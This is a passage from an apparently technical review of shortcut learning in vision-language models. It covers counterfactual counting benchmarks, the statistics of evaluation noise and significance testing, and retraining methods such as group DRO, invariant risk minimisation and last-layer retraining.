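That may be right, but the classifier had thousands of training examples. The images of five-legged animals had also probably gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing. In a similar test with four or five plain rectangles, the classifier scored 99.4% and the VLM 65.5%. The VLM therefore had trouble using the encoder's information even when no learned bias overrode it.

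### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that makes it easier to tell whether a model is answering from habit or counting poorly. The test has 554 pairs of realistic images that differ in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the counts are small. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, and people checked every pair and marked where the altered part was.

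People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. These figures somewhat overstate individual accuracy, because each answer is a majority vote of 25 people. To qualify, participants had also taken a practice test in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew to expect odd pictures.

The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered images, the models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers and another wrong number in 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their mistakes. It would have made up a third if the models had picked wrong answers at random, because each question offered three wrong choices and only one was the usual count.

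Newer models still have this weakness, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The best open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered images. Larger models did better within most open families. In Vo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 30.7%, compared with 17.05% for the earlier models, but most of its improvement came from counting chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%.

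Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several ways of weakening the habit.

| Change | Effect on accuracy with altered images |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot" | Almost none |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | +4.3 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | +4.3 points |
| Let the model reason first (four models) | +3.8 points |
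| Increase the model's attention to the counted parts (14 models) | +3.3 points |

Changing the name made no difference, but blurring the rest of the picture helped, which suggests that recognising the subject in the image triggers the habit. The gain from increased attention is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best of twelve settings for each model, but it still suggests that the models had some evidence they were not using. No change recovered more than a tenth of the 42-point gap, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

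### Flipping the right answer

Concept Hacking applies the same idea to basic knowledge of the physical world. In *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a question about a bridge that stretches into the distance. An ordinary bridge looks narrower further away but has the same width throughout. In the altered picture, the bridge actually tapers. The question and the irrelevant surroundings stay the same, but the correct answer reverses.

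The team made 45 such pairs and ran 209 models on them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, read the results as follows:

- Right on both versions: the model understands the concept.
- Right only on the ordinary version: it uses a shortcut.
- Wrong on the ordinary version: it lacks the concept, whatever it answers on the altered one.

Most models scored above chance on both the ordinary and the altered pictures, but below people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones, while others did the reverse.

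The labels for these last two groups suggest a larger difference than the test can show. On a two-choice question, a model that gives both versions the same answer is right on exactly one, so a fixed habit could put it in either group, depending on whether the habit gives the right answer for the ordinary picture. Unlike the two-by-two table above, this design has no irrelevant edit, so it can't show whether a model that changed its answer was responding to the taper or to something else in the new picture.

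Large and small models appeared in each group, so size alone did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that larger models become more reliant on shortcuts instead of moving towards understanding, but this evidence doesn't show that size made the problem worse.

### When text and image disagree

Text supplied with an image, like a habit learned in training, can compete with the image as the basis for a model's answer. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs an image, a question and a passage of text that was true, false or irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the true and false passages for most of the tasks. The instructions included a warning that the text might contain errors.

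To measure which source a model trusts, the researchers first get its answer from the image alone and from the text alone. They keep only the questions where these differ and calculate

text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers).

The table shows results on general questions from VQA v2.

| Model | Accuracy with image alone | With a false description added | Text preference with false text |
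| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Like texture bias, text preference excludes answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B has a fairly low text preference but still lost 35 points. The models in this test are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

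Trusting text can help a model. A true description raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy to 92.3%. Ideally, a model would follow the text only when it is the better source. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true text and others with false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy with false descriptions from 28.7% to 71.3%. But its accuracy with true descriptions fell to 87.6%, so it made less use of helpful text.

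Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow whichever source, text or image, gave them the more confident answer, which is reasonable. Phi-3.5 also relied more on the text when it came before the image, which is harder to defend because the order doesn't indicate which source is right.

### Is it sensible to rely on prior knowledge?

Someone who glimpses a five-legged dog through fog should probably conclude that they miscounted. By the same reasoning, a model that answers "four" may be making good use of what it knows. Bayes' rule shows when this defence works:

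odds of five legs after seeing the picture = odds beforehand × P(picture | five legs) / P(picture | four legs).

Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs. If a five-legged dog is 100 times as likely as a four-legged dog to produce a particular blurred picture, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the dog has four legs. If a five-legged dog is ten million times as likely to produce a particular sharp picture, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it has five. The same prior knowledge therefore justifies answering "four" for the blurred picture but not for the sharp one.

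Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested whether VLMs weigh evidence in roughly this way. In one of their images, an eagle sits on a pirate's shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They blurred such images or added noise, and measured how strongly each model preferred the expected answer when it had no image. They then fitted

log-odds that the image wins = a log(clarity) − b (strength of prior) + c.

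The two terms add because Bayes' rule multiplies odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Both weights were reliably positive in ten of eleven open models. The weight on clarity was also positive in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Models therefore rely more on prior knowledge when an image is less clear, as a sensible observer would.

But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the variation in the open models' choices. Even with undamaged images, these models chose the expected answer in 18–36% of cases when the image contradicted it. Sharpening the unexpected object or raising its contrast did not help, although restoring it in a heavily blurred image did. Lack of visual clarity is therefore a poor explanation for the errors on undamaged images.

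Warning a model that some images are altered also tests the defence, because it makes five-legged dogs much less surprising. If the model now expects one picture in ten to show a five-legged dog, the odds after seeing even the blurred picture are about 11 to 1 in favour of five legs. A model that relied on prior knowledge only because the alternative was so rare should therefore change many of its answers, but the warning in CounterCount raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

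A picture that is clear to people might still be unclear to the model. The fault would then lie in the model's vision, and relying on prior knowledge could be its best option. The results for o4-mini, which abandoned the usual count but still miscounted, fit this explanation. But a model with poor vision should be unsure of its answers. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate their confidence, the ratings averaged 91%, although only 18% of the models' answers were right.

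The defence is strongest when the evidence is small, blurred or possibly hidden. The models Vo and colleagues tested scored 0.4% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.6% on the larger shoe logos. In CounterCount, models gave the usual count for 64–67% of images with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added. In an ordinary photograph, a missing leg is usually out of sight, so "four" is often a good answer even when only three legs are visible, but this doesn't justify answering "four" when five are in plain view.

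Guessing the usual answer may maximise average accuracy, but it is harder to defend when the purpose is to find unusual cases, as it often is with medical scans. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest flagging risky questions in advance by asking the model each question without the image to see how strong its prior is. This could be useful, but it would miss many errors because prior strength and image clarity predict little about individual answers.

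## Telling brittleness from chance

Some of the drops in these experiments amount to only a few questions. A model's score can fall after an irrelevant change because the change misled it, because the test happened to include questions on which the change misleads it, or because its answers vary from run to run.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model gets a share a of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

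√(a(1 − a)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 questions it runs from 47% to 53%.

This interval applies to the larger pool, which is nearly always what claims about brittleness are about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on such a pool from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The latter varies between runs but has no sampling error.

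### Counting the flips

Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 original images and 74% after an irrelevant change. If these scores came from two unrelated sets of questions, the 95% interval would extend nearly 12 points either side of the 6-point drop. But the questions are the same, so most of the luck in choosing them affects both scores equally. A paired comparison takes this into account by comparing the model's two results on each question.

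Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 8 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The other 90 provide no evidence about whether accuracy changed. If the image change had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the ten changed answers would be equally likely to have gone either way. The chance of eight or more going from right to wrong would then be 56/1,024, and doubling it to allow for a change in either direction gives a p-value of 0.11. This is the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

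| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to wrong | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong to right | 2 | 20 |
| Accuracy drop | 6 points | 6 points |
| 95% interval for the drop | −0.1 to 12.1 points | 4.1 to 7.9 points |
| Exact p-value | 0.11 | about 0.000000001 |

The test needs the number of changes in each direction, not just the net change. In an example from *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), two classifiers differ by 0.1 percentage points on 10,000 items. The p-value is 0.006 if that gap comes from 11 disagreements one way and 1 the other, but 0.15 if it comes from 25 and 15. The smallest drop on Distract-Bench, 6 questions out of 506, would be significant at the 0.05 level only if no answer had flipped from wrong to right.

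McNemar's test can miss brittleness because it detects only a net change in accuracy. If 50 answers go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, it finds no drop, although the model has broken the invariance requirement 100 times. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found something similar when they stored a language model's numbers less precisely to save computation. One version flipped 8.7% of 25,282 results with no loss of accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a drop far too large to be chance on that many questions.

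Even with the same images, between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped when Kübler and colleagues reran the model or changed only the software or hardware. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of flips after an irrelevant change with the number after a plain rerun. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of control by comparing a model with itself.

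The flip rate also determines how many questions a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop d at the 0.05 level, it needs roughly

n = 7.85 × flip rate / d².

With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 questions. Miller's own example, with slightly different assumptions, gives 969.

A model that fails one version of a question will often fail the others, so ten versions of one question provide less information than ten separate questions. Ignoring this can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Averaging the scores for each question first, or resampling whole questions, corrects for this in DynaMath, which has 5,010 versions of 501 questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles both paired and grouped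 data.

### A red circle or a blue one

In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) studied changes to the appearance of the markers used in visual questions. Some questions in the benchmark BLINK refer to points marked on a photograph. In the relative-depth task, the model must decide which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the semantic-correspondence task, it must find the marked point in a second image that matches a marked point in the first. Changing the markers' appearance looks irrelevant because they only show where to look, and BLINK itself mixes dots, boxes and arrows.

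BLINK has only about 100 questions per task, so Feng and colleagues used two larger datasets to build VPBench, which has roughly ten times as many. They tested nine VLMs, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The default marker was a small red circle with a label above it, and 16 alternatives varied the marker's colour, shape or size, or the label's text, size or position.

Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 21%. On VPBench's depth questions, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red, but Gemini ranked first among the nine models when they were blue. No marker style was best or worst for every model. Feng and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned to look for red circles in particular, which would be a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

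Their detailed results for semantic correspondence are less dramatic. Changing the colour never moved a model's accuracy by more than 4 points. Shrinking the label text had the largest effect. It lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 17.1 points, dropping it from third place to sixth, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.9. With the other 15 styles, no model moved more than one place. Small text is also a doubtful example of an irrelevant change, because a model has to read the labels to report which point it has chosen.

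Feng and colleagues report that the choice of marker can lift InternVL3-8B, a small open model, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. They credit a square marker in their introduction, but in their results the square dropped InternVL3-8B from fourth place to eighth, while larger label text raised it to third. This demonstration apparently used 85 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/85. With the larger text, InternVL3-8B went from 65 correct answers to 66, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 66 to 65. The square's net loss of 11 answers is harder to attribute to chance than these one-answer changes, although the researchers had deliberately looked for combinations of marker and questions that would affect this model.

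### Resampling and compression

Feng and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from each half of VPBench, keeping the marker the same. The models' rankings still changed considerably from set to set. These changes come only from sampling error and would occur even if markers had no effect on the models' answers.

Scores varied less when they did the same with MME, a more conventional VLM benchmark. Part of this difference is expected, because sampling error is larger when accuracy is closer to 50%. Feng and colleagues put typical accuracy at 30–60% on tasks like BLINK's and 80–90% on more established ones. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points at 50% accuracy but 3.6 at 85%. So the larger spread does not by itself mean that models handle marked points less reliably.

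JPEG compression produced a similar contrast. Feng and colleagues compared their default setting with quality levels of 70, 80 and 90, which produce images that people see as almost identical. Rankings on BLINK's depth task shifted noticeably, while only one pair of models changed places on MME. But with about 100 questions and several models within a point or two of each other, one or two changed answers can reorder a ranking. Counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and comparing those counts with the same counts from a rerun at the default setting, would show whether compression had any effect beyond chance.

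### The paired bootstrap and the ratio R

To test whether a marker's effect was larger than sampling error, Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate accuracy on this set with the default marker and with the alternative, and take the difference.
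3. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.
4. Call the effect significant if the interval excludes zero.

For the earlier example with 80 and 20 flips, the interval would again be about 4 to 8 points. The method gives much the same answer as McNemar's test, but it also works for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

They also define a ratio,

R = average variance of the difference between markers / variance of the default accuracy,

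where both variances are across bootstrap samples and the average is over the alternative markers. They read an R of 1 or more as a sign that changing the marker disturbs accuracy at least as much as drawing a new test set. They report no values for it, and the formula measures something else. For a single marker and right-or-wrong answers, it reduces to

R = (f − d²) / (a(1 − a)),

where f is the share of answers that flip, d is the accuracy drop and a is the default accuracy. The number of questions cancels out. The following table assumes a default accuracy of 80% and ten flips per 100 questions.

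| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy drop | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0 points | 0.63 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 points | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | 0.56 |

R grows with the number of flips and shrinks slightly as they become more one-sided. For a given number of flips, it is highest when accuracy doesn't change, so it can't be used to show that a marker lowers accuracy.

R is still a useful measure of how much a marker changes which questions the model gets right. With no flips, R is 0. If the two sets of answers had the same accuracy but were otherwise unrelated, R would be 2. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to the variance of one model's score, which corresponds to an R of about 1. An R near 1 would mean that a new marker changes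 the results about as much as switching to a different model, which would be remarkable. Part of that change could be run-to-run variation, so the natural baseline is R for a rerun with the default marker.

### Running the same test again

Current models' results can vary a lot between runs. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026), each model attempted each of 161 tasks about scientific images three times, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% in all three runs, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

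Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore solved about 30% of the tasks in some runs but not others. When a task has mixed results over three runs, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so any two of Kimi's runs should disagree on about 20% of the tasks (32 of the 161), compared with about 8% for GPT-6 Astra. If Kimi ran once on the original images and once on copies with an entirely harmless change, its retention would be only about 83%. About as many tasks would flip from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so these flips shouldn't often produce a false drop in accuracy, but they make a real drop harder to detect.

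Setting the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to zero doesn't always eliminate variation between runs. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 43 video clips five times. Its accuracy averaged 73.0%, and the best and worst runs differed by 7 points, or three clips. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

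Many errors recur, which suggests a systematic cause. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When a model failed on the same image in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 42–74% of the time, depending on the model. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Of the models that Vo and colleagues ran five times on questions about animals' legs, two gave the same answer across runs about 93% of the time but got most answers wrong.

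Repeated runs cannot replace a larger set of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task it checked. It warns against using this figure to compare models, because the figure leaves out the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. *BOP-Refer* (2026) used variation between runs to judge which gaps between models were too small to count, so its threshold is probably too lenient for claims about new images.

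Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs usually matters more than the choice of questions. This is compatible with the warning in *VANTAGE-Bench*, because pairing cancels much of the variation due to the choice of questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B ran at temperature zero. When variation between runs matters most, averaging several answers to each question helps a lot. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging reduce the smallest significant gap to 2–4 points, from 11 points with an unpaired comparison of single runs.

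### Trying many changes

A researcher who tests 16 harmless markers has a good chance of finding one that seems harmful. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. With 100 questions and a flip rate of 10%, the largest of the 16 drops would average between 5 and 6 points by chance alone.

Feng and colleagues found at least one significant marker for every model. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce that result for all nine models only about 0.5% of the time, so some of the effects are very probably real. But with 144 comparisons per task, about seven would be significant by chance. Each model's comparisons also share one set of default answers, so an unusually good default run would make all 16 alternatives look harmful.

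The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.003 for 16 markers. Kübler and colleagues offer a less crude method, designed for several benchmarks, that would also work for several markers. It compares the largest standardised drop with simulations of how large that maximum would be if every flip were equally likely to go in either direction. Another option is to pick the worst marker on one set of questions and measure its effect on a new set.

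### What to report

A reader can check nearly everything above if a study reports a few numbers. The example is an invented test of 16 marker styles.

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Number of independent questions | 1,000 |
| Accuracy before and after the worst change | 80.0% and 74.0% |
| Flips in each direction | 80 right to wrong, 20 wrong to right |
| Drop with its 95% interval | 6.0 points (4.1 to 7.9) |
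| Repeats | 3 runs; two runs on the originals differ on 24 answers |
| Average and worst drop | 1.8 points over all 16 styles, 6.0 for the worst |
| Correction for several tests | Threshold of 0.003 for each style |

The average and the worst case measure different things, as they did in the adversarial game on CLEVR, and the worst case means little without the number of changes tried. Naming the main comparison also helps. *FutureBench* (2026) designates one McNemar test as primary and labels the others exploratory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording every adjustment to a test procedure and its effect on the results. Such a record would also show how many marker styles someone tried before publishing one.

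Feng and colleagues recommend averaging over several marker styles and releasing clean images with the point coordinates, so others can draw their own markers. They also suggest treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. This is sensible when only overall scores are available, but it can hide a real difference that a paired test would detect.

The interval matters most when a study finds no significant drop. With 8 and 2 flips in 100 questions, the p-value of 0.11 does not establish that the model is robust, because the interval includes drops of up to 12 points. To support a claim of robustness, researchers can decide beforehand how large a drop they would tolerate, then check that the whole interval falls below it.

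## Retraining classifiers and robot policies to ignore a shortcut

When a drop in accuracy is too large and consistent to be due to chance, a developer can try to retrain the model to stop using the shortcut. Adding hard examples may not be enough. For example, training RN on the rearranged CLEVR scenes that had fooled it made it only marginally more robust. Most repair methods instead change how much each example counts or which part of the network learns from it. Which method to choose depends largely on what the developer knows about the training data.

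### When every example has a group label

A group label records both the right answer and the shortcut feature, as in "waterbird on land". If every training example has one, the simplest fix is to rebalance the groups, either by dropping examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size or by giving examples from the smaller groups more weight in the loss.

Suppose a training set has 95 majority examples and 5 minority examples. A rule that follows the shortcut gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so its average accuracy is 95%, and it gives each of its answers a probability of 95%. A rule that follows the core feature gets 80% of each group right (76 and 4 examples) and gives each of its answers a probability of 80%. The loss on an example is −log(probability given to the right answer), and the table shows this loss averaged in three ways.

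| Rule | All examples count equally | Both groups count equally | Worst group only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 0.20 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| Core feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut plus five memorised exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the shortcut because its loss is 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the core feature. Counting both groups equally gives each minority example 19 times the weight of a majority example and raises the shortcut's loss to 1.52. Even with its confidence lowered to 50%, the shortcut rule would have a loss of 0.69, so the core feature is now the better choice. But a network that can memorise the five exceptions has no loss left to reweight, and it will still get new minority examples wrong.

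Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in the last column. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(θ; x_i, y_i),

where g is a group, n_g is its size and the sum runs over its examples. Sagawa and colleagues do this gradually, with a weight q_g for each group:

1. Draw a training example and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
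3. Update the network with the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

Groups with a high loss therefore gain influence until the network improves on them.

Memorisation was a serious obstacle. In CelebA, a test dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. With the usual settings, networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, and group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation with a much stronger penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, this lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that cannot fit every example fits the rare groups worst. With group DRO, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%.

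After tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 88.0% for rebalancing and 63.7% for standard training. Its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of standard training. Rebalancing did not help on MultiNLI, a text dataset in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for spotting contradictions. It scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly less than standard training, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Rebalancing uses fixed weights, which can overemphasise a rare group at the expense of the others, whereas group DRO shifts weight to other groups once a group's loss has fallen.

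The method's main assumption is that the developer has defined the right groups. It can tolerate some errors in them, but it does not protect against a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

### When the data come from several sources

A developer without group labels may still know where each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Keeping the two sets separate instead of pooling them shows that the link between cows and grass varies, so a classifier should not depend on it.

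Invariant risk minimisation treats each source as a separate environment and seeks features for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version trains a network Φ to minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies the network's output. If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the network incurs a penalty.

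Arjovsky and colleagues tested this with coloured digits like those in the gradient starvation experiment. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training environment and 90% of the other, but was usually wrong in the test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a network that read every digit correctly could score only 75%. The digit is equally reliable in both training environments, but a network that follows colour should be 80% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second. No single level of confidence suits both, so the penalty never disappears.

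Standard training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% on the test images. Invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% on the test images, not far below a network trained on grey digits, which scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

This success has been hard to extend. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method did no better than standard training on another version of the coloured digits, although training on grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports further failures of the practical version, most clearly when colour, rather than the digit, was the stable feature. The method assumes that the shortcut's strength varies between environments while the core feature's does not. If grass appeared behind 90% of the cows in both countries, comparing their photographs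 would not help the method identify grass as the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee only for linear models, and it requires many environments.

### When the training set has no labels for the shortcut

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's own mistakes to find likely minority examples:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time.
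2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Repeat those examples many times in the training set and train a new network on the result.

In the example with 95 and 5, a network that had learned only the shortcut would get exactly the five minority examples wrong. Including each of those five 19 times would balance the groups without needing group labels.

The method assumes that the network learns the shortcut before it learns the core feature or memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse with shorter or longer training. The first network misclassified 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. Images of this kind made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set.

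Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. But Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats using a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than for standard training tuned with the labels. The labelled set can be small, since 119 images were enough for Waterbirds, but labelling it still requires knowing what the shortcut is.

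### When a small balanced set is available

If developers need some labelled examples for tuning anyway, they can also train on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on the full, unbalanced training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, and freeze the rest.
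3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which all the groups are the same size.

This assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but relied too heavily on the backgrounds when they were present. Its earlier training on ImageNet probably helped it recognise the birds.

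They also trained networks from scratch on images that, like those of Shah and colleagues, pair a digit with a harder picture. A new last layer could usually recover the harder feature. It could not when the digit matched the label in every training image and the harder pictures were photographs of vehicles, the pairing with the largest gap in difficulty.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier methods. Subsampling in the table means dropping examples until the groups are equal.

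| Method | Group labels used | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set, for tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% |

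Group DRO and deep feature reweighting each do better on one dataset, so the table shows no clear winner. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, which takes minutes and needs far fewer labels than Group DRO. The comparison dates from 2022 and uses an image classifier, ResNet-50, so it is a poor guide to which method would work best on a current VLM. In 2026 LaBonte and Muthukumar still listed Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting among the most popular methods, but noted that both rely on assumptions about learned features that theory does not yet justify.

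The last layer can only use the features the lower layers compute. Retraining only that layer on stylised images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to just 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gives 81%.

### Training a model to look at the right region

Another kind of label marks the part of each image that contains the evidence. Explanation-guided learning uses these labels during training, often to shape the model's attribution map, a picture of which pixels most affect its answer. Researchers hope that a model whose map highlights the right object will also base its answer on that object.

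Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this hope with images in which they controlled every cue. They pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the task was to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. There were ten classes, and the shortcut matched the correct one 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, depending on the version of the training set. One test set kept the same link between shortcut and class, and another assigned the cues at random.

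They compared four additions to ordinary training. Two of them change the images:

- Show the item alone on a plain background and train the model to name it.
- Cover the item and train the model to be equally unsure of all ten classes.

The other two act on the attribution map:

- Penalise any part of the map that falls outside the item.
- Reward a map that matches the item's outline.

Showing the item alone worked best, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Shaping the map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although it increased the share of the map that fell on the item by up to 14 points. A map that fell more on the item was therefore not a reliable sign that the model used the shortcut less. The map shows how the answer responds to tiny pixel changes, so training may reduce that response outside the item without stopping the model from using the coloured square.

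To measure shortcut use directly, Dembinsky and colleagues gave the models images with only the item or only the cue. They calculated

foreground preference = accuracy with the item alone − accuracy with the cue alone.

Showing the item alone during training increased this preference most reliably for squares and for strongly linked backgrounds. It was less effective against the tint, which also covers the item and so remains when the background is removed.

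Checking whether a map describes the model correctly does not solve the problem either, because a correct map of a model that relies on the square highlights the square. With the most strongly linked backgrounds, training on the item alone improved accuracy and foreground preference, but all six types of map then described the model less accurately.

The accuracy gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by its score on the random-cue test and then reported that same score.

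### Robot policies that ignore the instruction

A vision-language-action model is a VLM extended to control a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the left", and outputs movements. If every demonstration of one task has a blue towel in the background, the model can learn to identify the task by the towel and ignore the instruction.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. In training, task A always came with visual cue A and task B with cue B. At test time they crossed the pairs, giving the instruction for A with cue B and the instruction for B with cue A. The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

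The rate of wrong-task attempts separates shortcuts from other failures. In one simulation where the cue was the camera angle, the policy π0 succeeded in 0% of crossed trials and SmolVLA in 10%. But π0 attempted the wrong task 99% of the time and SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA's failures had some other cause. Both policies had trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a policy learns a shortcut.

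Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features alone. The classifier learns in the usual way, while the visual part of the policy learns to make the classifier fail. Its weights θ_v change by

−η (∇L_action − w ∇L_task),

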